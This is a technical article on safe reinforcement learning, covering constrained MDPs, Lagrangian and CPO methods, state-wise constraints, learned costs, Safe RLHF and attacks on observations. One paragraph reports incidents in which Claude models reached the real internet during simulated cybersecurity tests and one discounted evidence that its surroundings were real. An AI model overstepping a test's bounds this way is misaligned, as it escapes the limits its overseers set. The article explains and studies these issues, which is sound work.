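# Safe reinforcement learning under unknown observations: constraints, risk measures, shields and anomaly detection compared

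## Reinforcement learning, safety and what makes an observation unknown

Reinforcement learning trains an agent (a robot, a game player, a piece of control software) by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep harm within limits. All of its methods rely on something that the agent learned, or that its designers assumed, before deployment. An observation unlike anything in training can therefore make each of them less reliable, though in different ways.

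### The basic model

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the environment is in some state s. The agent picks an action a, the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent collects a reward r. "Markov" means that the current state and action settle the odds of what comes next, so that the earlier history adds nothing. A policy, written π(a | s), is the rule that turns a state into an action or into probabilities over actions. It is usually a neural network. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of rewards with later ones scaled down:

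G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that at γ = 0.99 a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, which gives the agent a reason to reach it sooner. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the episode ends at the next step. With γ = 0.95 and steps of a tenth of a second, the agent in effect plans about two seconds ahead. This matters for safety because the formula discounts harm too. At that setting, a penalty of 50 ten seconds from now counts for about 0.3.

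An MDP assumes that the agent receives the state itself, but real agents rarely do. They receive an observation o, such as a camera frame, which the state s produces with probability p(o | s), and the model becomes a partially observable MDP. In Murphy's example, many places in a building could produce the same image of a door, and each may require a different action. In principle, the agent should keep a belief, meaning a probability for every state given all it has observed and done so far, and update it by Bayes' rule. Computing exact beliefs takes far too much computation in most problems, so practical agents use the last few observations or a network with memory instead.

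### Safety as a limit on cost

Designers often write harm into the reward as a negative number, but then enough reward can offset any amount of harm. The alternative is to track harm as a separate number, the cost, which is 1 at a step where, say, the robot hits something and 0 otherwise. A policy is then safe if its expected total cost stays within a limit, whatever its reward. *ProSh* (2025), a paper on blocking risky actions during training, uses this definition, as do all constrained MDPs.

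One small decision is enough to compare the methods. A robot has to cross a building and can take a short route or a long one. The short route earns a reward of 10 and has a 2% chance of a fall on dry floor. The long route earns 6 and has no risk of a fall. A fall has a cost of 1. Methods that combine reward and cost into a single number subtract 50 for a fall instead. The robot earns the route's reward even if it falls, so a fall on the short route turns 10 into −40. There is only one decision, so no discount factor is needed. On dry floor, the short route is worth 10 − 0.02 × 50 = 9 on average, against 6 for the long one, so a robot that maximises average return will take the short route.

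After deployment, a shiny patch unlike anything in training appears on the short route. The robot has a 40% chance of falling on it, so the short route is now worth 10 − 0.4 × 50 = −10, while the long route is still worth 6. The two routes would be worth the same if the chance of a fall were 8%. To choose the better route, the robot only needs to estimate whether the chance is above or below 8%, but it has no data for that estimate.

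The robot can do harm both while it learns and after deployment. To find out that the short route carries a 2% chance of a fall, it has to walk that route, and 1,000 practice trips cause about 20 falls. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that many methods break their safety limits during learning, particularly when the agent explores new states or actions. Training in a simulator can move those falls onto a computer, but it does not prevent harm after deployment, when 1,000 trips over the patch would cause about 400 falls, however gently the robot had learned. Safety at one stage does not imply safety at the other, and a method may guarantee neither. According to *ProSh*, traditional methods that penalise cost tend towards a safe policy but give no formal guarantee, either during training or for the final policy.

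García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the field to include safety "during the learning and/or deployment processes". They sort the methods by what the designer changes. Some methods change the objective, so that the agent maximises its worst-case return, a mix of return and risk, or its return subject to a constraint. Others keep the objective and change how the agent explores. Ordinary exploration takes a random action some fraction of the time, however dangerous that action is. Safer versions start from demonstrations, let a teacher intervene, or use a measure of risk to guide exploration. For example, the winning entry in the helicopter task of a 2009 competition began with neural networks that cloned error-free teacher policies, which prevented many crashes.

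The division leaks a little, as García and Fernández concede, since an agent with a new objective will also explore differently. For unfamiliar observations it has a larger gap. Both halves are mainly about how a policy comes to be, and neither has an obvious place for a component that checks a finished policy at work, which is where shields and anomaly detectors often sit. (A teacher who gives advice on request comes closest.)

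### Five kinds of unknown observation

People call an observation "out-of-distribution" when training made it improbable or never produced it. That description covers several different events. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a useful way to pull them apart. They write the probability of everything that happens in one step as a product:

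p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

On their account, the distribution shifts only when one of these factors changes. Obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule keep producing new observations without any shift. If the same obstacles start to jump two cells per step, the dynamics have shifted.

The first case is a corrupted reading of a familiar state. The floor is dry, as in training, but a smudge on the lens makes it look shiny. Only p(o | s) has changed. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* that a smudge produces the same error frame after frame, unlike the random noise that researchers usually inject in tests.

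An observation can also be unknown because the state itself is new. In the example, the camera works perfectly and the floor really does have a shiny patch, which could not have occurred in training. The image may look the same as one caused by the smudge, but the short route is still worth 9 with the smudge and is worth −10 with the patch. An agent can therefore detect that an image is unfamiliar without knowing whether it is dangerous.

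The dynamics can also change while the states stay familiar. If the rubber on a robot's feet wears smooth, the same step from the same place ends in a slip more often, even though the floor is the same and the camera still works. The change is in p(s′ | s, a). Nasvytis and colleagues call changes of this sort semantic anomalies and changes to the observation alone sensory anomalies. The terminology is not settled. An earlier proposal reserved "out-of-distribution" for changed dynamics, which left no name for corrupted observations, the subject of much of the existing research. Both kinds of anomaly can also occur at once, as when ice in a hailstorm spoils a self-driving car's camera images and makes the road slippery.

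Hidden state need not involve any change. Suppose the 2% chance of a fall has a cause. On one day in twenty, a thin film of water that the camera cannot detect covers the floor. The chance of a fall is 40% on those days and zero on the others, so the overall chance is still 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. The image of a dry-looking floor now stands for two different states, and a policy trained on it learns the response that is right for their average, which is the short route. That route is also right on dry days, but it is badly wrong on wet days, when it is worth −10.

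Now suppose a pipe starts to leak, so that the film is there every day. The robot sees the same dry-looking floor it has met thousands of times, but the chance of a fall has risen from 2% to 40%. The observation is familiar, but its meaning has changed. An observation's meaning here is p(s | o), the probability of each state given what the agent observes. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on both p(o | s) and p(s), so it can change because the sensor changed or, as with the leak, because some states became more common.

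A policy that copes with one of these kinds of change may fail on another. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published tests of robot-hand control in which the evaluators changed either the colours of the scene, which counts as a new starting state, or the camera's position and angle. Under the harder settings, PIE-G lost about 30% of its training success rate when the colours changed and 81% when the camera changed. SGQN lost 64% and 43%, so which method held up better depended on the kind of change. (The losses are approximate because the training scores come from digitised learning curves.) In results they collected for a simulated running robot, modest noise on its observations cut the return from 5,751 to 901, a loss of 84%, while noise of the same nominal size on its actions cut it by 34%. Noise of the same nominal size may not be equally severe in the two cases, but it would still be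 rash to call a policy "robust" without specifying the kind of change it can handle.

### Why a single observation can be silent

No detector can recognise a changed meaning from the observation alone. A detector whose only input is o gives the same output, or the same probability of an alarm, whenever o is the same. The dry-looking image is the same before and after the leak, so the detector's rate of correct alarms on that image after the leak equals its rate of false alarms on ordinary trips, whatever algorithm it uses and however much data it was trained on.

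*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes the counterpart in ordinary classification, called concept shift, in which the distribution of inputs p(x) stays the same but p(y | x), the right label for a given input, changes.

Collecting many observations does not always help either. Wibowo and colleagues construct a case with two states, left and right. At first, 70% of episodes begin on the left, and the camera reports the side correctly. After the change, only 30% begin there, and a mirrored camera swaps the two sides. "Left" comes up 70% of the time in both periods, so even a million starting frames would not reveal the change. An agent that keeps a belief is worse off here than an ignorant one, because on receiving "left" it would be certain that it was on the left, and it would be wrong every time. The change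 can be detected only when the agent moves and the picture shifts the wrong way.

Movement can provide evidence with little harm. A single image of the floor gives no hint of worn feet, but a few small slips may do so before any fall. If the film from the leak causes no small slips, the evidence is the fall itself. Suppose the robot makes one trip a day and its designers give a permanent leak an initial probability of one in a thousand. A fall is twenty times as likely with the leak as without it (40% against 2%). After one fall, the probability of a leak is still only about 2%. After falls on two successive days it is 29%, and after three it is 89%. A robot that waits for good evidence of this kind will fall several times first.

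More context can also make matters worse. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed incidents in which its Claude models had reached the real internet during cybersecurity tests whose prompts told them they were in a simulation. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 discounted considerable evidence that its surroundings were real. Separate instances of that model, given the same outputs without the preceding context, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system.

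### Chance, ignorance and things with no record

Safe reinforcement learning deals with two kinds of uncertainty, aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance in the environment. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on measuring both kinds in classifiers, defines it as the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the true distribution perfectly. A robot that knows the fall rate on dry floor is exactly 2% still can't tell whether it will fall on this trip. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the distribution itself, such as not knowing whether the patch causes falls 1% of the time or 40%. García and Fernández make the same distinction but call the two kinds inherent and parameter uncertainty.

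What counts as chance depends on the model, however. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that a coin toss counts as chance until somebody measures the coin's full physical state. The same is true of the film of water. Without a moisture sensor, the robot can only treat the 2% as chance. With one, it can tell the nineteen safe days from the one day at 40% and take the long route on that day.

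Textbooks also describe epistemic uncertainty as the reducible kind. In the most cited wording, from Kendall and Gal (2017), it is "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a counterexample in which a hidden quantity J has two equally likely values. The training data carry no information about J at any sample size, so the field's usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, the mutual information between J and the thing to be predicted, stays at log 2 (one bit). A single observation from outside the training distribution reveals J exactly. The paper concludes that more data from the same distribution can reduce some kinds of ignorance, but others require data from a different one.

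This seems right, and it is the difference between an observation that was improbable in training and one that had probability zero. If a shiny patch turned up on one trip in 10,000, a robot with 10,000 training trips would miss it with probability 37%, and a robot with 100,000 trips would almost certainly meet it. Longer training is a remedy in that case, but it doesn't help if no training floor could ever be shiny. The robot's log would show zero shiny patches whether it missed them by chance or could never have met them, so telling the two cases apart requires knowing how the training data was produced.

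Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic sign detector built for Europe. A rare European sign may appear in too few training images for the network to learn it. A Chinese sign lies outside the conditions the designers built the system for. The paper also describes a third case, in which the sign was in the training data but the network never learned it because the designers tuned training for the best overall score. Such a sign is unknown to the policy even though it would be familiar by any count of the training data.

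The patch in the example has probability zero, so its fall rate can't be estimated from experience and has to be assumed. If the robot's designers assume that shiny floor resembles dry floor, the rate is 2% and the short route is better. If they assume that anything new is dangerous, the rate is above 8% and the long route is better. If they assume nothing, the network will still output an action for the shiny image, and that action will depend on how its training on dry floors extrapolates.

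## Constrained Markov decision processes: a budget for expected harm

A common way to keep harm within limits is to give the agent a budget for it. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is an MDP with a cost function alongside the reward and a limit d on the total cost. (There can be several costs, each with its own limit.) The agent looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

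where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t. The E stands for an average over everything that chance can vary: the starting state, the agent's own random choices and the environment's responses. Some versions drop the discount factor or use the average cost per step. Eitan Altman developed much of the theory in the 1990s. Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, rewrites the problem as a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly when the model is small and known.

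With a budget, the designer doesn't have to decide how much reward a unit of harm should cancel, which is hard to get right. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe region. The robot incurred very high costs when the fixed penalty was 1 per unit of cost, and never learned to earn any reward when it was 5.

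### Why the best policy may toss a coin

Suppose the robot with two routes has a budget of 0.01 falls per trip. Always taking the short route causes 0.02 falls per trip, which is too many. Always taking the long route causes none, but it earns only 6 and leaves the budget unspent. If the robot takes the short route with probability q, it falls 0.02q times per trip on average, so the largest q it can afford is 0.5. It then earns 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, and no other policy within the budget earns more. (These figures leave out the 50 points for a fall, because the budget now takes care of falls.)

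An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that never chooses actions at random. Under a constraint, the best policy may have to. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, published in 1989, proves that with K limits on long-run average costs, an agent never needs to randomise in more than K states. The result assumes finitely many states and actions and some regularity in how the agent moves between states. Under those conditions, a robot with one budget and a thousand junctions needs to choose at random at one junction at most.

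Even one random choice may be unwelcome. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. But if the robot can't randomize, it has to take the long route every time, and its earnings drop from 8 to 6. The best deterministic policy is also harder to compute. Finding it is NP-hard for most popular constraints, so nobody knows an efficient exact method, although the same paper gives efficient approximations for a broad class of them.

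### Putting a price on harm

Most practical methods turn the constrained problem back into an ordinary one by charging for cost:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost. The short route is worth 10 − 0.02λ and the long route is worth 6, so the two are equal at λ = 200. The robot always takes the short route when λ is below 200 and always takes the long route when λ is above it. The original example set the penalty to 50, so the robot took the short route and fell 2% of the time, twice the present budget.

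Nobody knows the right price in advance, so the algorithm learns it together with the policy. The agent makes a batch of trips and estimates its reward and cost. It then shifts the policy a little in the direction that increases J − λJ_C. Finally it adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + K(J_C − d))

Here K is a step size. The penalty weight on harm rises if the agent has exceeded its harm budget and falls, though never below zero, if the agent has stayed under it, and then the cycle repeats.

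However, the cost tends to oscillate around the limit. The multiplier λ is a running sum of the amounts by which past costs exceeded the limit, so it keeps rising while the cost is too high and peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The policy then overcorrects, and λ takes a while to come down again. In the two-route problem, if training adjusts q directly in small steps, q changes at a rate proportional to 4 − 0.02λ and λ at a rate proportional to 0.02q − 0.01. These are the equations of a frictionless spring, so q and λ circle around 0.5 and 200 without settling.

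A policy network adds another delay, because it has to relearn its behaviour whenever the Lagrange multiplier crosses the critical value. In a small three-state problem in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), the multiplier crossed that value after about 382,000 batches of experience, but the policy switched only after about 390,000.

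Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised the update as a familiar device from engineering. A controller that reacts only to the accumulated error is an integral controller, and integral controllers are known to oscillate. The usual remedy is a PID controller, which adds a proportional and a derivative term:

λ = max(0, K_P(J_C − d) + K_I × (accumulated overspend) + K_D × (latest rise in cost))

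The proportional term raises the Lagrange multiplier as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it as soon as the cost falls, which damps oscillations. The derivative term raises the multiplier when the cost is rising, even before it reaches the limit. It ignores falling costs, so it doesn't slow their decline.

Stooke and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robots that incur a cost when they touch hazards. The plain method oscillated or overshot in most of the environments. In one of the hardest, where a twelve-jointed robot has to press buttons, the proportional term eliminated the oscillations and kept the reward high. Making the integral term faster also eliminated them, but it lowered the reward because the Lagrange multiplier then jumped between its extremes. The proportional term improves training without changing the constraint, and the agent still has to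 incur costs to find the right multiplier.

### What zero duality gap promises

Penalizing harm is a good substitute for constraining it only if the best penalty gives the same result. For any penalty λ, the maximum of L is at least the best reward achievable within the budget. In the example, this upper bound is 10 − 0.01λ for λ up to 200 and 6 + 0.01λ beyond. Its minimum is 8, at λ = 200, which equals the reward of the best constrained policy. The duality gap, the difference between this minimum and the constrained optimum, is therefore zero.

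Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that this holds in general, even though expected reward is a complicated function of the policy, provided rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets the constraints with room to spare. The proof describes a policy by how often it leads to each pair of state and action. Total reward and total cost are weighted sums of those frequencies, and any mixture of two policies' frequencies can be achieved by another policy. The best reward is therefore a concave function of the budget. For the robot, it is 6 + 200b for a budget b up to 0.02, and 10 after that. The multiplier is the slope of the first part, 200, so permitting one more fall per thousand trips there raises the best reward by 0.2. The result requires randomised policies. If the robot may not randomise, its best reward is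 6 while the upper bound stays at 8, which leaves a gap of 2.

The theorem equates two numbers but does not provide a policy. With a Lagrange multiplier of 200, every policy is equally good, including the one that always takes the short route and exceeds the budget. In an example from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in a third place between them. Flipping a fair coin at every step solves the problem. With fixed multipliers, the agent either neglects at least one region or is indifferent between all policies. Training with adjustable multipliers satisfies the requirements only on average over time, by switching from one wrong policy to another. If an engineer stops the training and deploys the current policy, that policy may therefore violate the constraint.

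One solution is to train a policy that takes the Lagrange multiplier (the penalty weight on the constraint) as an additional input, and to keep updating the multiplier after deployment. In a simulation, the policy had to monitor four regions for required shares of the time, ranging from 5% to 20%, and it met the requirements in all 100 runs.

Neural networks weaken the theorem a little further. If a network can imitate any policy to within an error ε, Paternain and colleagues bound the loss by an amount proportional to ε/(1 − γ), which grows as the agent plans further ahead. They note that the usual networks, which output the mean and perhaps the variance of an action, can't represent every distribution. The theorem also assumes one fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025)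 constructs a problem where the duality gap is nonzero because those probabilities are known only to lie in a range. The gap returns to zero when the range shrinks to a point.

### Keeping each update within the budget

Lagrangian training allows the agent to exceed the harm budget while the multiplier is still adjusting. Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every intermediate policy close to the budget as well. CPO computes its multipliers from scratch at each update, so they don't accumulate from past violations and overshoot.

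An update starts with a batch of experience from the current policy π_k. From it the algorithm estimates advantages. The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is how much more cost to expect after action a in state s than after the policy's usual behaviour there. Such estimates hold only for policies similar to the current one, because a very different policy would visit other states. CPO therefore confines the search to a trust region, the set of policies whose average difference from π_k (measured by KL divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions) is at most δ. Within it, CPO looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward that satisfies

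J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

That still takes too much computation to solve for a network with thousands of weights, so CPO approximates the cost by a linear function. If θ stands for the weights, θ_k for their current values, b for the gradient of the cost and c for the amount J_C(π_k) − d by which the current cost exceeds the budget, the constraint becomes c + bᵀ(θ − θ_k) ≤ 0. The resulting problem is small and easy to solve. Because the approximation may be inaccurate, the algorithm shortens the proposed step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraint. If no policy in the trust region satisfies the linearised constraint, CPO takes a recovery step that reduces cost without regard to reward.

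A robot that starts with the long route would raise q a little at each update and stop at 0.5. If a bad update raised q to 0.9, recovery steps could bring it back down. This all depends on the estimated fall rate. A thousand trips on the short route produce 20 falls on average, but could plausibly produce only 12. The robot would then estimate a fall rate of 1.2%, take the short route on 83% of trips and fall 0.017 times per trip on average, while calculating that it was within the budget.

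CPO also comes with a worst-case bound, even with perfect estimates. After an exact update from a policy within the budget, the cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

where ε_C is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400 times ε_C, which is hardly a useful limit. A stricter version of the update would satisfy the constraint exactly, but its steps are too small to be practical.

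In the experiments of Achiam and colleagues, CPO did much better than the bound, keeping the cost near the limit in every task. A Lagrangian baseline sometimes overshot the limit badly, for instance when the four-legged robot learned to run at around iteration 350. However, Stooke and colleagues later reported that simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better on Safety Gym. *CSPO* (2026) describes C-TRPO, a 2025 successor to CPO that builds the constraint into the measure of distance between policies, which makes updates near the limit more conservative.

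Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) point out in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* that CPO's practical approximation may violate the constraint during training. Their algorithm guarantees, with a chosen probability, that updating a safe policy produces another safe policy, provided each update uses enough episodes. In the two-route problem, with a safety margin of 0.005 in their formula, a 90% guarantee would require at least 240,000 trips for a single update.

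### The budget on a floor the robot has never seen

Now the shiny patch appears on the short route. Suppose the network responds to it as it does to dry floor, so the robot takes the short route half the time. The chance of a fall on that route is now 40%, so the robot falls on 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of trips, twenty times the 1% budget.

Training succeeded in producing a policy with J_C ≤ 0.01, but J_C is an average over the floors that occurred in training, and the patch was not among them. The penalty of 200 per fall would be more than high enough to make the robot avoid the short route if it used the correct fall rate, because the route would then be worth 10 − 0.4 × 200 = −70. But the finished policy no longer calculates with the penalty. It maps images to actions, and nothing in training determined what it should do with this image.

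A robot that keeps adjusting the multiplier λ after deployment, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose, would do better. Suppose λ is just below 200 when the patch appears. A fall raises λ by 0.99K and a trip without a fall lowers it by 0.01K, so after one fall the robot takes the long route for about 99 trips. In the long run it falls once in a hundred trips, whatever the new fall rate is. This works only if the robot registers its falls and has a safe alternative, and it cannot prevent the first fall. If λ started at 0 with K = 1, the robot would fall about 205 times on the patch before it switched to the long route.

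### Limits for every state

A robot can also stay within the average budget during training and still be dangerous on some days. In the version of the example with an invisible film of water, the chance of a fall on the short route is 40% on one day in twenty and zero otherwise. A robot that tosses its coin every day falls on 20% of trips on wet days and never on dry ones. Its average is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 falls per trip, exactly the budget. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, consider this reliance on averages the main deficiency of expected-cost constraints. They argue that a car has to keep its distance from other vehicles all the time because a collision can happen in a single step.

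One alternative is a limit that must hold in each state separately. A stricter alternative is an almost-sure constraint, which requires the total cost to stay within the budget with probability one. With a moisture sensor, the robot can tell wet days from dry ones, and the three constraints lead to different behaviour. The almost-sure budget here is zero falls.

| Constraint | Short route on wet days | Falls per wet-day trip | Average reward, all days |
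|---|---|---|---|
| Expected falls at most 0.01 over all days | 50% of trips | 20% | 9.90 |
| Expected falls at most 0.01 on each kind of day | 2.5% of trips | 1% | 9.805 |
| No falls, with probability one | never | 0 | 9.80 |

On dry days, the robot takes the short route under all three. In the first row, it runs a 20% chance of a fall even when its sensor detects a wet floor, because the dry days leave part of its harm budget unused. The stricter limits barely reduce the reward here. They would reduce it much more without the sensor, since a robot that can't tell wet days from dry ones can rule out falls only by always taking the long route, for a reward of 6.

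A chance constraint instead limits the probability that the total cost exceeds the budget. An anytime constraint requires the running total to stay within the budget at every moment, which is at least as strict as an almost-sure limit on the final total. Designers can also limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst outcomes. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) requires the constraint to hold after every history that the policy can reach. It proves that some deterministic policy is then optimal, because a randomising policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, each of which must be acceptable by itself. The coin-tossing robot violates this requirement whenever the coin picks the short route.

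Enforcing such limits during learning requires compromises like those in CPO. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) aims to satisfy state-wise constraints with high probability. Its theoretical update takes very small steps, so the practical version uses a trust region, a recovery step and a line search.

Lin and colleagues start from a list of safe states and train an emergency controller to stay among them as long as possible. The probability of remaining safe for n steps shrinks roughly like Λⁿ, and the emergency controller maximises Λ for the case where the ordinary controller picks the worst action. If each step is one trip, Λ is 1 for the long route and 0.99 for the coin-tossing robot, which has a 37% chance of completing 100 trips without a fall. The method learns from experience which actions lead out of the safe set, whereas a shield blocks actions by a rule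 stated beforehand.

None of these constraints protects the robot on the shiny patch. Suppose the moisture sensor reads "dry" there because the patch is polish, not water. The robot then takes the short route every time and falls on 40% of trips under all three constraints, including the one that permits no falls. It does worse than the coin-tossing robot without a sensor. A stricter limit changes only how the policy treats states where training could measure the cost, and these did not include the patch.

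### When the cost itself has to be learned

So far we have assumed that the robot knows how much harm a fall does. In many tasks, people can recognise unsafe behaviour but can't write a formula for it. One approach, inverse constrained reinforcement learning, infers the limits from expert demonstrations. If experts consistently avoid a high-reward action, it is probably forbidden. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, object that good demonstrations are hard to collect and that it is easier to label a finished trajectory as safe or unsafe.

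They train a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step, to predict those labels. Safety can then depend on history, as when an action is harmless once but dangerous if repeated. The policy also receives the summary, because it could not fully comply with such constraints without it.

In *TRACES*, Low and Kumar (2025) go further and assume that the designer knows neither the costs nor the budget. A label for a whole trajectory does not show which steps made it unsafe, so their method, TraCeS, estimates the probability that the trajectory is safe after each step. Each step's score is the new probability divided by the previous one. If the probability goes from 0.98 to 0.97 and then to 0.40, the last step scores 0.40/0.97 ≈ 0.41 and is treated as mainly responsible for the drop. The product of the scores is the probability that the whole trajectory is safe, so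 their logarithms add up as costs do. An ordinary Lagrangian method can therefore train the policy under the constraint that a given share of trajectories be safe (90% in the experiments). On simulated control tasks, the results came close to those of an agent that knew the true costs.

Scores can't exceed 1, so in this model a later action can't make up for an earlier unsafe one. This assumption is reasonable for falls, but less so for dangers an agent can undo.

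The weak point is again the data. Low and Kumar justify the method by noting that the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the number of labelled trajectories grows. That holds for trajectories like the labelled ones, but the policy keeps changing in response to the model and may move towards behaviour that the model wrongly rates as safe. To reduce this risk during training, TraCeS labels new trajectories and retrains the model on them. In the experiments, a script that knew the true rule supplied the labels, but after deployment there may be no one to do so.

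A cost model outputs a number even for an input unlike any in its training data. If all labelled trips were on dry floor, the model might rate the patch as 2% dangerous, 40% or anything else, because the rating does not affect the training loss. A low score can therefore mean either that many similar trips were safe or that the data contained no similar trips. With a learned cost, both the policy and the cost model must extrapolate to the new input.

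### A cost budget for language models

*Safe RLHF*, by Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), is the best-known application of learned costs to language models. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. Raters often face a conflict, because the more helpful of two answers to a dangerous question may also be the more harmful one. Dai and colleagues therefore asked raters to judge helpfulness and harm separately, and trained a reward model to score helpfulness and a cost model to score harm. Because raters also marked each answer as safe or unsafe, zero on the cost scale separates harmful answers, which score above it, from harmless ones, which score below.

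Training then maximises the language model's average reward while keeping its average cost below a limit near zero, with a Lagrange multiplier that adjusts throughout. After three rounds of this training, the share of harmful answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, fell from about 53% to about 2.5% on the team's evaluation prompts.

That was a large improvement for a model of its time, but the constraint, like the robot's, limits only an average, in this case over the training prompts. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1 and the constraint holds, although one answer is very harmful. Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call it safety compensation when excessive caution on some prompts offsets unsafe answers to others. They penalise violations prompt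 by prompt instead, so that a very safe answer to one prompt can't offset an unsafe answer to another.

Separate limits for each prompt fix the averaging problem, as separate limits for each state do for the robot on wet days. But they apply only to prompts in the training set. When a request has an unfamiliar form, perhaps because someone disguised it to get past the training, the language model extrapolates from the prompts it has seen. An operator can also check the answer with the cost model, but that score is an extrapolation too if raters never judged anything similar.

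## Constrained policies under corrupted observations and changed dynamics

A constrained policy keeps to its budget in the environment where it trained. A designer may also want it to stay within budget even if its observations are slightly wrong or the environment responds a little differently to its actions. The usual approach in both cases is to limit the size of the error and require the policy to meet its budget under the worst error within that limit.

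### Observations that may be slightly wrong

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models corrupted observations with a state-adversarial MDP. In this model, an adversary ν replaces the true state s with another state ν(s) before the agent receives it. The agent chooses its action from ν(s), but the environment transitions from s. A set B(s) lists the permitted replacements, usually states close to s. For a car that locates itself by GPS, B(s) could contain every position within the receiver's margin of error, and the worst of these might send the car into a wall. The adversary is a way to calculate the worst that a sensor error could do, and need not represent a person.

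Unlike an ordinary MDP, a state-adversarial one may have no policy that is best in every state, even among those that randomise. In a three-state example, the adversary swaps the observed states so that the normally optimal policy always takes the wrong action and earns nothing. A policy that acts at random still earns something because it ignores its observations. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the loss of reward is at most proportional to the largest change in action probabilities that a permitted observation error can cause. They therefore penalise such changes during training, which makes the policy smoother.

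### Why the best policy has no slack

That work concerned only reward. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) studied what the same errors do to an agent with a cost budget. They call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best policy within the budget. Every tempting policy exceeds the budget, since otherwise it would be the best one within it. If a problem has no tempting policies, the designer can drop the constraint and maximise reward. The two-route problem has tempting policies. At a budget of 0.01 falls per trip, any policy that takes the short route more than half the time earns more than 8 and falls too often.

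In a tempting problem, the best policy uses the whole budget. Suppose a robot takes the short route on only 40% of trips, falling 0.008 times and earning 7.6 per trip on average. Before each trip, it could switch with probability 1/6 to the tempting policy of always taking the short route. Its average falls would then rise to the budget of 0.01, and its average earnings to 8. Mixing in the tempting policy this way improves any policy that has some budget left.

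In longer tasks, the agent has to remember the coin toss until the episode ends, so the proof enlarges the class of policies to include this memory. An agent that can choose any action probabilities doesn't need the memory, by the same visit-frequency argument used to prove zero duality gap. A more restricted agent, such as the robot that can't randomise and leaves its whole budget unused, may need it.

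A policy that already uses its full safety budget will exceed it if a misreading makes risky actions more common. For example, the robot with a moisture sensor and an average budget of 0.01 falls per trip takes the short route on every dry day and half of the wet ones, and earns 9.90. If the sensor gets stuck on "dry", the robot always takes the short route, and its falls double to 0.02 per trip even though its reward rises to 10. If the sensor gets stuck on "wet", the reward drops to 8, but the falls stay within budget at 0.01.

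Earlier attacks on reinforcement learning agents tried to lower the reward. Liu and colleagues propose two others, one that picks the permitted observation leading to the highest expected cost and one that picks the observation leading to the highest expected reward. The second attack can also make the agent unsafe. An optimal policy already earns the most reward possible within the cost limit, so if the attack raises that reward, the agent is now following a tempting policy and must be exceeding the limit.

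### How much cost a wrong observation can add

For a policy π that is within its budget d when it observes correctly, they prove that its cost under any permitted error is at most

d + 2LεC_m · [1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)²] · [p_s + γ/(1 − γ)]

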